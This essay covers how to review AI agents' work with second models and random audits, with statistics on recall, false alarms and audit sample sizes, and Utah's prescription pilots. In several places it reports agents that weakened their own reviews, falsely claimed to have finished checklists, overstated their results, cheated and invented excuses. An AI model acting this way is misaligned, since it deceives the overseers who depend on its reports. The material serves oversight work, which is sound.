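After choosing a reviewer, an organisation must decide who starts the review, what the reviewer sees and looks for, how to confirm its findings, and who acts on them. These choices affect how many defects a review catches and how much time people lose to false alarms, though even a well-run review misses many defects.

### How much a second review finds

Song Tae-Eun's *When Does a Second Model Help?* compared self-review with review by a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function, 150 in all. Song had each piece reviewed three times in each of ten set-ups, for 900 review sessions. In four set-ups, Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work. In the other six, the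 reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the original request.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38–40% | 28–29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25–29% | 29–31% |
| Opus 4.6, original conversation | 28% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20–24% | 34–35% |

GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was not significantly higher than a fresh Opus session's (32.3 against 28.6). The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0 to 27.0, no better than the 27.1 Opus scored when it reviewed its own work in the original conversation.

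Using two reviewers made a larger difference. A fresh-session Opus review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session Opus reviews found 64 (42.7%). According to the published counts, the first Opus session missed 94 errors, of which GPT-5.4 caught 29 and another Opus session caught 8. These were the best results for each kind of pair. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Opus pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

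On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Opus sessions may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being in a different model family. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

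The best reviewer also depended on the kind of work. On code, a fresh Opus session had an F1 score of 40.7, compared with 37.2 for GPT-5.4 given the original request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors in code but raised more false alarms. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 and the fresh Opus session 24.5, and every set-up with an outside model scored higher than every set-up with Opus. These comparisons rest on ten pieces of each kind, and Song did not test them for significance.

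The experiment's planted errors may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. A program matched the findings to the errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand, so a finding could get credit for naming the right line even if it described another problem. The program also compared the findings with Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted what Opus found. Song could not verify the records of Opus's reviews against the model's raw output, and excluded one run of 30 because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. Several of these problems affect the Opus reviews in particular, which makes the 14-point gap between the mixed pair and the two Opus sessions less certain.

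Models reviewing the same work also often find different real defects. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) studied a software team that had two to four models review its work independently. The team confirmed 154 defects across 18 pieces of work, mostly code. Of these, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. Most models found between 47% and 64% of the confirmed defects in the work they reviewed.

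Those figures depend on how the team built its answer key. A Claude model helped draft the key from the reviewers' findings, and a maintainer reviewed it and checked the most important claims against the source code. Claude models were also among the reviewers, so the key may be biased for or against them. The key consists almost entirely of defects that at least one model found, which makes every model's recall look better than it was.

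The study also can't show that the extra reviewers had to come from other model families, because the team never ran the same model twice on the same code. Stone reports that one developer's models found 33.6% of the defects on average, while models from two developers found 57.1%. But this calculation assumes that a developer's models missed every defect in work they never reviewed, which inflates the benefit of adding a second developer's models.

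*Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) compared the two directions of review on 1,000 real proposed code changes, 500 written with Claude Code and 500 with OpenAI's Codex. Caridad works for Greptile, which sells AI code review, including a feature that sends code to a model other than the one that wrote it. Caridad compiled about 1,500 known bugs from sentiment analysis, votes and the projects' histories, and counted only the serious ones.

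| Author of the code | Found by Claude Opus 4.7 | Found by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

In both rows, the outside reviewer did slightly better. But only GPT-5.5 found more bugs in the other model's code than in its own. The post claims both models did, but Opus found 60.0% of the bugs in Claude's code and 53.7% in Codex's. Both reviewers did worse on Codex's code, so its bugs may have been harder to find.

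The outside reviewer's advantage was only 2.0 points on Claude's code and 3.2 on Codex's, and the post gives no uncertainty intervals. GPT-5.5's recall was also very low until Caridad told it to aim for about seven to ten comments per review. If one instruction can change recall that much, differences of two or three points could easily come from the wording of the prompt.

The blogger clementzach found a larger gap in August 2026 with two cheap models on short Python problems. A model's odds of catching a bug were about a third lower when it had written the code itself. But review by either model rarely turned a failing program into a working one.

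### Starting the review

The agent that did the work should not start its own review. Greenblatt, in his essay for Redwood Research, reports that agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to much less critical reviews. He suspects the agents had learned a general tendency to play down problems. Some of his agents also printed the phrase confirming that they had completed an exit checklist when they had not.

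A script outside the agent's control avoids both problems. It can start a review whenever the agent declares a task finished, use the same instructions every time, and choose a reviewer based on which model did the work. Greptile's software has to infer which model wrote the code from clues such as a commit note that names Claude, but an organisation running its own agents can record the exact model for each task.

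The script should also save a fixed copy of the work, because files may change while the reviewer is reading them. The UT Austin course slides *Models should verify each other* recommend recording every change at the start of each round, including files the agent has created but not yet committed. The reviewer can read the project but not edit it.

Read-only access matters because reviewers can break sound work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

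| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's solutions, it did more harm than good. In one case, it replaced a working method for calculating medians with a faulty one. A reviewer that only reports problems cannot break code directly, but a false report can still lead the original agent to break it.

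The results also show that reviewing isn't always the best use of a stronger model. Opus writing alone got 91.4% of problems right at $0.23 per problem, while GPT-5.5 writing with Opus reviewing got 89.7% right at $0.44 per problem.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer needs the original request, the finished work and the material the work is based on. Without the request, it can't tell whether the agent skipped something. Song found that withholding the request left GPT-5.4's score nearly unchanged and raised the Gemini models' scores by two or three points. These gains are small and Song didn't test them for significance, so they are a weak reason to withhold the request when skipped work is a main concern.

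The reviewer should receive source material in its original form. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that judges of news summaries did better when they could read the article, but that placing a correct reference summary beside it removed 82% of the gain in precision. A reviewer checking a report on 500 invoices should therefore have the invoices, not somebody's notes on them.

Giving the reviewing model more background can make its review worse. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 proposed code changes, and none found more than 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. The models did worse when given prepared background on the surrounding code than when given only the changes. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), irrelevant code retrieved as background was a significant cause of wrong comments. Letting the reviewer open files when it needs them is probably better than filling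 its instructions with files that might be relevant.

The agent's own account of its work is harder to handle. Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the agent cheated and overstated its results could look better to a reviewer than runs that achieved more.

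Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested part of this with a randomised experiment. Model judges assessed code patches, some with the agent's final message and some without it. The message had no detectable effect on how often the judges accepted failed patches. Both findings can be right, because Greenblatt described long write-ups of difficult, loosely defined projects, while Li's judges assessed individual patches. Hiding the write-up takes little effort, so it is a sensible precaution on large tasks.

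Logs, by contrast, can help a reviewer find problems. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 pieces of code written by agents. The reviewer always had access to the whole project. They measured recall against 882 problems that a model had identified by comparing the code with hidden reference solutions.

| Added information | Recall |
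|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| The agent's full work log | 25.9% |
| The agent's messages | 29.0% |
| A map of the log with links to the evidence | 30.4% |

The full log improved recall in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review software, perhaps because the useful parts were buried in long command output. An agent's messages can still help the reviewer. In one example, an agent adding a feature to a data-conversion library wrote that the feature would still follow users' custom conversion rules. The reviewer tested this with a rule that always returned 999, and the feature returned 1, so it had ignored the rule.

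The message was useful because the reviewer treated it as a claim to test. A two-stage review can provide this benefit without the risk of misleading the reviewer. The reviewer first examines the work without the agent's account and records its findings. It then receives the agent's messages and final report, and checks each claim against the work and the log.

### What the reviewer looks for

Asking a second model for its general opinion of the work is a poor way to get a review. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which puts agents through simulated workdays, five models read transcripts and answered whether the agent had handled the day well, without seeing the benchmark's list of specific checks. The benchmark's own judge failed 232 of the 446 runs, but four of the five models approved most of the failed runs. This evidence is indirect, because the judge had the checks but also worked from different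 material. Still, it suggests that a reviewer needs a list of what the work must achieve.

Greenblatt also found reviewers much more likely to miss cheating when he didn't tell them to look for it and name the type. In one case, a model combined several solutions and described their differences without clearly saying that one involved cheating. It immediately confirmed the cheating when he asked about it. In another, he asked a model to show him some examples from a dataset of questions that took several steps to answer. It presented them neatly, although each question gave away one of the intermediate answers. It identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

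Instructions for a review could look like this:

```
Review the attached work against the attached request.
Treat everything the author wrote about the work as a claim to check.

1. List each requirement. Mark it met, not met or unclear, and give
   the line, page or row that shows this.
2. Look specifically for:
   - skipped parts and placeholders
   - deleted or weakened tests, and code that recognises test inputs
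   - results, checks or sources that do not exist
   - simulated results presented as real ones
3. For each problem, give its location, the requirement it breaks,
   and an input, calculation or quotation that demonstrates it.
4. List suspected problems that you could not confirm separately.
5. If you find no problems, write "no findings". Do not edit the work.
```

The second item should change with the task. For a literature review, it might name citations that don't support their claims. Greenblatt's example of simulated results came from cybersecurity work, where an agent may legitimately simulate part of an attack during development but then wrongly report the simulation as a success.

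The fourth item is included because reviewers sometimes find a defect but don't report it. Caridad describes a review in which GPT-5.5 identified a deadlock, where two parts of a program wait for each other forever, but reported only a less serious problem. Caridad attributes this partly to Codex's built-in review instructions, which favour a short list of problems that the code's author would want to fix. By default, Codex posted one or two comments per review, while Opus posted seven or eight, some of which were praise or warnings about hypothetical problems.

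The fifth item gives the reviewer an easy way to report that the work is fine. Greenblatt noticed that models sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that the work had some. One model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there was none.

### False alarms and how to confirm findings

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often AI reviewers reject correct code. They gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models judged from the description alone whether each program met the requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, 74% when it also had to explain its answer, and about 88% when it also had to propose a fix for anything it rejected.

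The effect was smaller in other models, and an explanation occasionally reduced false alarms. The models are also old, and some task descriptions may have been ambiguous. The common reasons for rejection are still useful to know. In 48% of the false alarms, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an example that would show it. In another 14%, it invented a requirement.

Jin and Chen then ran the original program and the model's proposed fix on the same tests. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they overruled the rejection. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of tasks, this cut the false-alarm rate from 46.0% to 8.7%, while recall fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. If 10% of an organisation's programs were defective, the share of rejections that were correct would rise from about 19% to 55%. Much of this improvement depended on the benchmark's tests,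 so an organisation with weak tests would gain less and might dismiss real defects.

False alarms take up time because somebody has to investigate each one. In Song's experiment, the outside models raised an average of about 3.8 findings per review that matched no planted error. Some may have been real defects that Song hadn't planted, but a reader would still have had to check them. If each check takes five minutes, a team that reviews 50 pieces of work a week would spend almost 16 hours on these checks.

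The reviewer's own labels don't solve this. In the same experiment, outside models rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but they also gave those ratings to 55% of the findings that matched nothing. Stone reports that reviewers sometimes marked findings as "verified" while citing files that did not exist. Models from another family can also raise false alarms about things missing from their training data. These made up about 9% of the unmatched findings in Song's experiment, and most were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist.

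Review findings should be confirmed with evidence that someone can reproduce. For code, the strongest evidence is an input that makes the program break one of its written rules, which a script can rerun. For a report, it may be a recalculated figure or a passage that contradicts the claim. A separate model session can check findings that a script can't. In the sample review instructions in *AACR-Bench*, for example, another agent has to establish whether each reported problem is real.

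Stone's team found that when two reviewers independently flag the same line, their agreement is a reliable sign of a real defect. But agreement should only affect which findings are checked first. More than half of the team's confirmed defects were each found by only one model, so requiring two reviewers to agree would have discarded them.

Findings that nobody can confirm or refute should go to a person if the consequences could be serious. The rest can go on a separate list, and somebody can occasionally check a few at random. If many turn out to be real, the confirmation step is too strict.

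### Who decides

Once the findings are confirmed, the agent that did the work can fix the problems. It should answer every finding, because an agent may otherwise fix the easy ones and ignore the rest. UT Austin's course numbers the findings, and the agent must list each number under one of four headings: addressing, pushing back, investigating or acknowledged. A program can then detect any finding that the agent left out or answered twice.

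The agent may dispute findings, since some will be wrong, but it needs evidence. In the course's example, a reviewer reports that no test covers two customers with the same user number. The agent replies with the name of a test that covers this case and fails on the old code. The reviewer can confirm the answer in the next round.

A person has to approve any decision to leave out something the request required. When reviewers told Greenblatt's agents that work was unfinished, the agents often answered that it was future work, a documented limitation, or delayed by time constraints that did not exist. The reviewers often accepted these excuses.

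More rounds of discussion do not necessarily help. When Song asked Opus 4.6 to review its work again in the same conversation, concentrating on what it might have missed, precision was 21% and recall 23%, both lower than for its first review. Greenblatt suspects that repeated reviews also weaken later ones, because an agent that keeps revising its work to satisfy one reviewer may learn to satisfy others without improving the work. A limit of two rounds is reasonable. Reaching the limit does not mean that the work has passed, so if a serious disagreement remains, a person should receive the exact claim, the agent's answer and the evidence for each.

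When a second model's review finds no defects, it may still have missed some. A person has to decide whether that risk is acceptable for the work in question and whether the work needs further checks.

The risk also depends on the agent being reviewed. Li compared coding agents of different ability and found that the same judges accepted more of the failed patches from the more capable agents. Better agents fail less often, but their remaining failures seem to be harder to recognise. Greenblatt estimated that careful reviewing, with instructions and checks he had tailored to the problems he was seeing, had resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He thought a general-purpose set-up, without a person's judgement behind it, would have done worse.

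## Drawing a random audit and reading its result

A random deep audit can estimate how much defective work got past the tests, evidence checks and second model's review. An auditor selects tasks at random and checks each one thoroughly, for example by rereading all 500 invoices behind a total or rebuilding an analysis from the original data. Because the tasks are chosen at random, the share of defective ones in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in all the work.

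An audit finds few of the individual defects. Suppose agents finish 10,000 tasks in a quarter and 200 of them are defective. An audit of 2% of the tasks would include 4 defective ones on average, and the other 196 would stay in use. But an audit can also reveal a kind of defect that nobody was looking for, and the organisation can then often search for it everywhere. For example, if an audit shows that an agent left files unopened, a program can check the logs of every other bulk task for the same problem.

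### The chance of seeing a defect

Let *q* be the share of finished tasks that are defective. A randomly drawn task is sound with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* such tasks are all sound with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is defective is therefore:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *q* is 2%, 200 audits have a 98% chance of including at least one defective task. For a 95% chance, the organisation needs 149 audits, because solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or about 148.3.

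This assumes that the auditor notices every defect. If the auditor notices only 60% of them, each audit has a 1.2% chance of exposing a defect instead of 2%, and the number of audits needed rises to 249. An organisation that audits less thoroughly to save time therefore has to audit more tasks.

The total number of tasks makes little difference unless it is small. A company with a million finished tasks needs about the same 149 audits as one with 10,000. In a batch of 200 tasks with 4 defective, 105 audits are enough, because each sound task the auditor sets aside makes the next one drawn more likely to be defective.

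The draw should pick tasks one at a time from the whole list. Auditing all 149 tasks from a single day would be much less informative, because a wrong setting might have spoiled every task that day or none of them.

### What a clean audit supports

Suppose an auditor examines 100 tasks and finds nothing wrong. The defect rate might be zero, or it might be 1% and the draw was lucky. A standard way to set an upper limit is to ask which rate would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

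(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that *n* clean audits support a defect rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 100 clean audits, the limit is about 3%.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true defect rate were 3% or higher, 100 clean audits would happen no more than about 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 3%, which would also depend on what the organisation already knew about the agent. If the auditor notices only a share *r* of defects, the limit after *n* clean audits becomes 3/(*nr*), so 100 clean audits by someone who notices 60% of defects support a limit of only 5%.

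When some audits do find defects, a confidence interval shows which rates are reasonably consistent with the result. Suppose 6 of 200 audited tasks are defective, or 3%. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works well for small percentages. With *p* as the defective share of the sample and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

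For 6 defective tasks out of 200, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Four times as many audits would roughly halve the width. For example, 24 defective tasks out of 800 give an interval from 2.0% to 4.4%. With only 200 audits a quarter, a fall from 6 defective tasks to 3 could easily be luck.

You can also use the audit to estimate how well the earlier checks work. Suppose a second model's review caught defects in 9 of the 200 tasks, and the auditor finds defects in 6 others. The review caught 9 of the 15 tasks with known defects, a recall of 60%, with an interval from 36% to 80%. Any defects that both missed would make the true recall lower.

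These figures describe the agents and tasks in the sample. If the organisation switches to a new model, clean audits of the old one are weak evidence about the new one's work, and the count of clean audits should start again.

### Carrying out the audit

The organisation needs a complete list of finished tasks, because nobody can draw a task that is missing from it. The software that runs the agents should write this list. A large project also needs a consistent definition of a task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines a task by its purpose and effect, so a single contribution to research may consist of hundreds of code changes.

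The draw should happen after the tasks are finished. People who knew in advance which tasks would be audited could take extra care with those, making the sample look better than the rest. Someone outside the team should freeze the task list, pick the tasks with a random-number generator, and record the generator's settings so that another person can repeat the draw. The auditor should work from a saved copy of each deliverable.

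Neither the agent nor its manager should choose the tasks or the auditor. Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, the people responsible for a piece of work don't learn about the audit while the auditors prepare, and an auditor who had a meaningful role in the work must step aside. Auditors may drop a task they picked because it seemed risky, but they must audit every task drawn at random. Otherwise, they could gradually replace awkward tasks with easy ones.

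A sampled task that the auditor can't examine should not be counted as a pass. If files are missing for 10 of 200 sampled tasks and the auditor finds 6 defective tasks among the other 190, the defective share of the sample could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 10 is defective, to 8%, if all of them are.

The auditor should start with the request, the finished work, the source material and the tool logs, but not the test results or the reviewer's verdict. An auditor who knows the work has passed three checks may search less carefully. After recording the findings, the auditor can compare them with the earlier verdicts to see what each check missed. Auditors can use AI to navigate the work, but Bodkin and colleagues would require them to justify their conclusions from their own understanding.

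Auditors miss defects too. The organisation can estimate how many they miss by mixing a few tasks with known defects into the sample, or by giving some tasks to two auditors who work separately. Agreement between the two is reassuring, though both may miss the same defect.

Each defect needs a severity grade, and the organisation should define the grades before the audit. A scale could run from minor (the owner could use the work after a small correction) through serious (a conclusion is wrong or a part is missing) to critical (using the work could injure someone or cause a large loss). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a similar approach for an AI that renews medical prescriptions. When the AI and a clinician disagreed, the company Doctronic rated the case on a published scale of medical risk. All the cases reported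 in the first months fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

Separate grades also make the limits of a small audit easier to see. If 200 audits find 6 minor defects and no critical ones, then by the rule of three the critical-defect rate is probably below 1.5%. But a rate just under 1.5% may be far too high for work that could injure people.

Finally, the organisation should decide in advance what result will lead to wider checking. Suppose it tolerates a defect rate of 2% and sets the trigger at 8 defective tasks out of 200:

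| True defect rate | Chance of reaching the trigger |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 4% | 55% |
| 6% | 92% |

This trigger would probably catch a tripling of the defect rate within one audit, but it could easily miss a doubling. A single critical defect should trigger its own response, such as a search for the same problem in all similar tasks. Setting these rules early makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The team should also fix the number of audits in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the work seem better than it is.

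### Uniform and weighted draws

In a uniform draw, every task has the same chance of selection. A weighted draw gives a higher chance to tasks with high stakes or warning signs, such as a large payment or a reviewer's finding that nobody could confirm. Auditors usually find more defects for the same effort with a weighted draw.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks carry a warning sign, and these contain half of the 200 defective tasks. An organisation can afford 200 audits:

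| | Tasks | Defective | Uniform draw: audits | Defective tasks expected | Weighted draw: audits | Defective tasks expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning sign | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 150 | 15 |
| Without one | 9,000 | 100 | 180 | 2 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 4 | 200 | 15.6 |

The weighted draw finds almost four times as many defective tasks. But its 7.8% defect rate is higher than the rate across all tasks, because the sample contains a disproportionate number of risky ones. Weighting each audit by the number of tasks it represents corrects for this. An audit with a warning sign represents 1,000/150, or about 6.7 tasks, and an audit without one represents 9,000/50, or 180. On average, the weighted count equals the true total of 200 defective tasks.

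A single result can still be badly wrong. There is a 57% chance that the 50 audits of tasks without a warning sign include no defective task, in which case the estimate misses half of the defects. The uniform draw includes no defective task only 13% of the time. If every audit went to tasks with warning signs, the organisation would learn nothing about the 9,000 tasks without one.

Some audits therefore still have to be drawn uniformly at random. Warning signs are based on known defects, so a new kind of defect may not trigger any of them. A uniform draw also tests whether the signs work. If tasks without them fail about as often as tasks with them, the signs are useless. People or agents could also learn to avoid whatever attracts an auditor.

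An auditor can simply draw 100 tasks uniformly at random from the whole list and another 100 from those with warning signs. In the example, this would find about 12 defective tasks. Bodkin and colleagues advise reporting random audits separately from those chosen for risk, so that a change in what the auditors suspect doesn't look like a change in the quality of the work.

A stratified draw takes a set number of tasks from each group, such as a department or type of work, so that small groups aren't overlooked. Utah applied a similar idea in its rules for Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI could originally advance to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, a group could have advanced after only 10 prescriptions, and 10 clean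 results support an upper limit of only 26% on the error rate.

### Auditing people's understanding

A person who approves AI-made work without understanding it is unlikely to notice when it is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding at companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, study it, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of about 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.

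At least one person would have to adequately explain each important part of the design, the code and the research process. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team could give the missing explanations. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything.

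A fictional example in the proposal shows what the questions might reveal. A team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team's leader says the system excludes experiments that stop early. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the system instead gives those experiments the median score of the completed runs. The system could therefore promote a result from an unfinished experiment, and nobody present knows whether it has. All the tests have passed, and someone has reviewed every code change.

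Bodkin and colleagues use the detection formula to calculate how many random audits would give a chosen chance of seeing at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a modest budget of 17 audits a quarter. That is enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding, but it would probably miss a rare problem. If 2% of the work would fail, 17 audits would have only a 29% chance of including a failure. Even if all 17 were clean, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%. They acknowledge that auditors would need warning signs to detect lower failure rates early.

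Their evidence that human attention is declining comes from 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to 224 organisations involved in AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The median amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by 183% between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line:

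| Accepted code changes | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Accounts with 300 or more accepted changes in a quarter | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The comment counts cover only changes that a person reviewed. For changes with no detected AI use, comments per line fell by more than half, but this overstates the decline in attention because the changes also became longer. The published figures imply that comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10.

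The sharp drop in review for the busiest accounts is partly due to new repositories entering the data. In repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume alone, so some of its changes may come from ordinary automation. The study missed any AI use that left no trace, and open-source projects may differ from the private work of AI companies. The drop in comments suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but it doesn't measure how well anyone understands the code.

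Nobody has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22, which would take two auditors about three months. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours from the company's staff. One goal is for auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was ineffective.

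Even an effective version would not replace an audit of the work itself. In another fictional example, an engineer reruns a test after a suspicious result and wrongly treats the second result as proof that the problem doesn't matter. The team passes because it understands what it did, but its analysis is flawed, and an auditor looking for careless work should count that as a defect.

### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

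Utah is using staged audits for an AI's medical decisions. As Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the state has approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The AI can select only from preapproved topical treatments.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports how the company says physicians check the AI's prescriptions at each stage of the pilot. Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person.

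Other accounts differ on the review schedule and the number of patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the final reviews as weekly, but the state's own description matches the monthly schedule. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at roughly 500 more patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

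Utah set higher numbers for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician checks the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and the next 1,000 afterwards, followed by monthly random samples. The rule of three gives the highest error rates that would be consistent with perfectly clean results at each point:

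| Clean cases | Point in the schedule | Limit if physicians notice every error | Limit if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, end of stage 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 250 | Legion, end of stage 1 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 500 | Nolla, end of stage 2 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,250 | Legion, end of stage 2 | 0.24% | 0.4% |

These limits apply only if the AI stays the same and later patients resemble the early ones. Nolla's limit falls from 0.6% to 0.5% if its second stage covers 500 more patients.

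To advance, Nolla's AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but the Wilson interval for the true disagreement rate would run from 2% to 11%.

The first 100 patients also can't show how safe the AI is on its own, because physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it. If the second stage ends at 500 patients, only 400 of them will have received a prescription without prior approval. If none of those 400 had a serious adverse event, that would support a rate below 0.75%. The true rate may be far lower, since these are low-risk medicines, but 400 patients are too few to show it.

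Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. In a letter about Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, the American College of Physicians (ACP) warned that agreement rates alone do not establish that an AI is safe to use independently. Physicians also disagree with one another, so in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies' public reports to compare AI–physician disagreement with a measured rate of disagreement between physicians. In Nolla's first stage, the two independent reviews of each prescription could supply that rate.

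The third stage could be slow to reveal a new problem. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month, so physicians review 20. If 2% contain an error, a random sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance requires 149 reviews, which would take eight months. The pilot lasts one year and the first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves at most about nine months for the third.

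Reviewing every case with a side effect should reveal some problems sooner. If a severe adverse event or critical system failure occurs, Utah also requires the company to report it within 24 hours and physicians to go back to reviewing every prescription.

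## Whether audits make AI agents more careful

An audit can improve the quality of work as well as measure it. People who know an auditor may check any of their tasks have a reason to take care with all of them, including the many that nobody checks. AI agents differ from people in ways that weaken this incentive.

### The inspection game

Game theorists model the threat as an inspection game. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe it as a contest between citizens and inspectors, but a worker and an auditor face the same choices. The worker gains *g* by cutting corners and pays a penalty *p* if an audit reveals it. If auditors check a share *y* of tasks, cutting corners brings *g* − *yp* on average. A worker who cares only about these payoffs will therefore take care when:

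*yp* > *g*, or *y* > *g*/*p*

If an agent gains 1 from carelessness and the penalty for being caught is 10, audits must cover more than 10% of tasks for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. If auditors notice only 60% of the defects in the work they check, audits must cover more than about 17%.

The auditor also decides whether an audit is worth the effort. Suppose an audit takes 1 unit of effort and finding careless work is worth 20 units to the auditor. Auditing is then worthwhile only while more than 5% of the work is careless. Once the threat of audits has pushed the share below 5%, the auditor starts to skip or rush them. Cutting corners then benefits the agent again, and the share of careless work rises. In the simplest version of Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, the two rates keep circling around a balance point, which in this example is 10% for audits and 5% for careless work.

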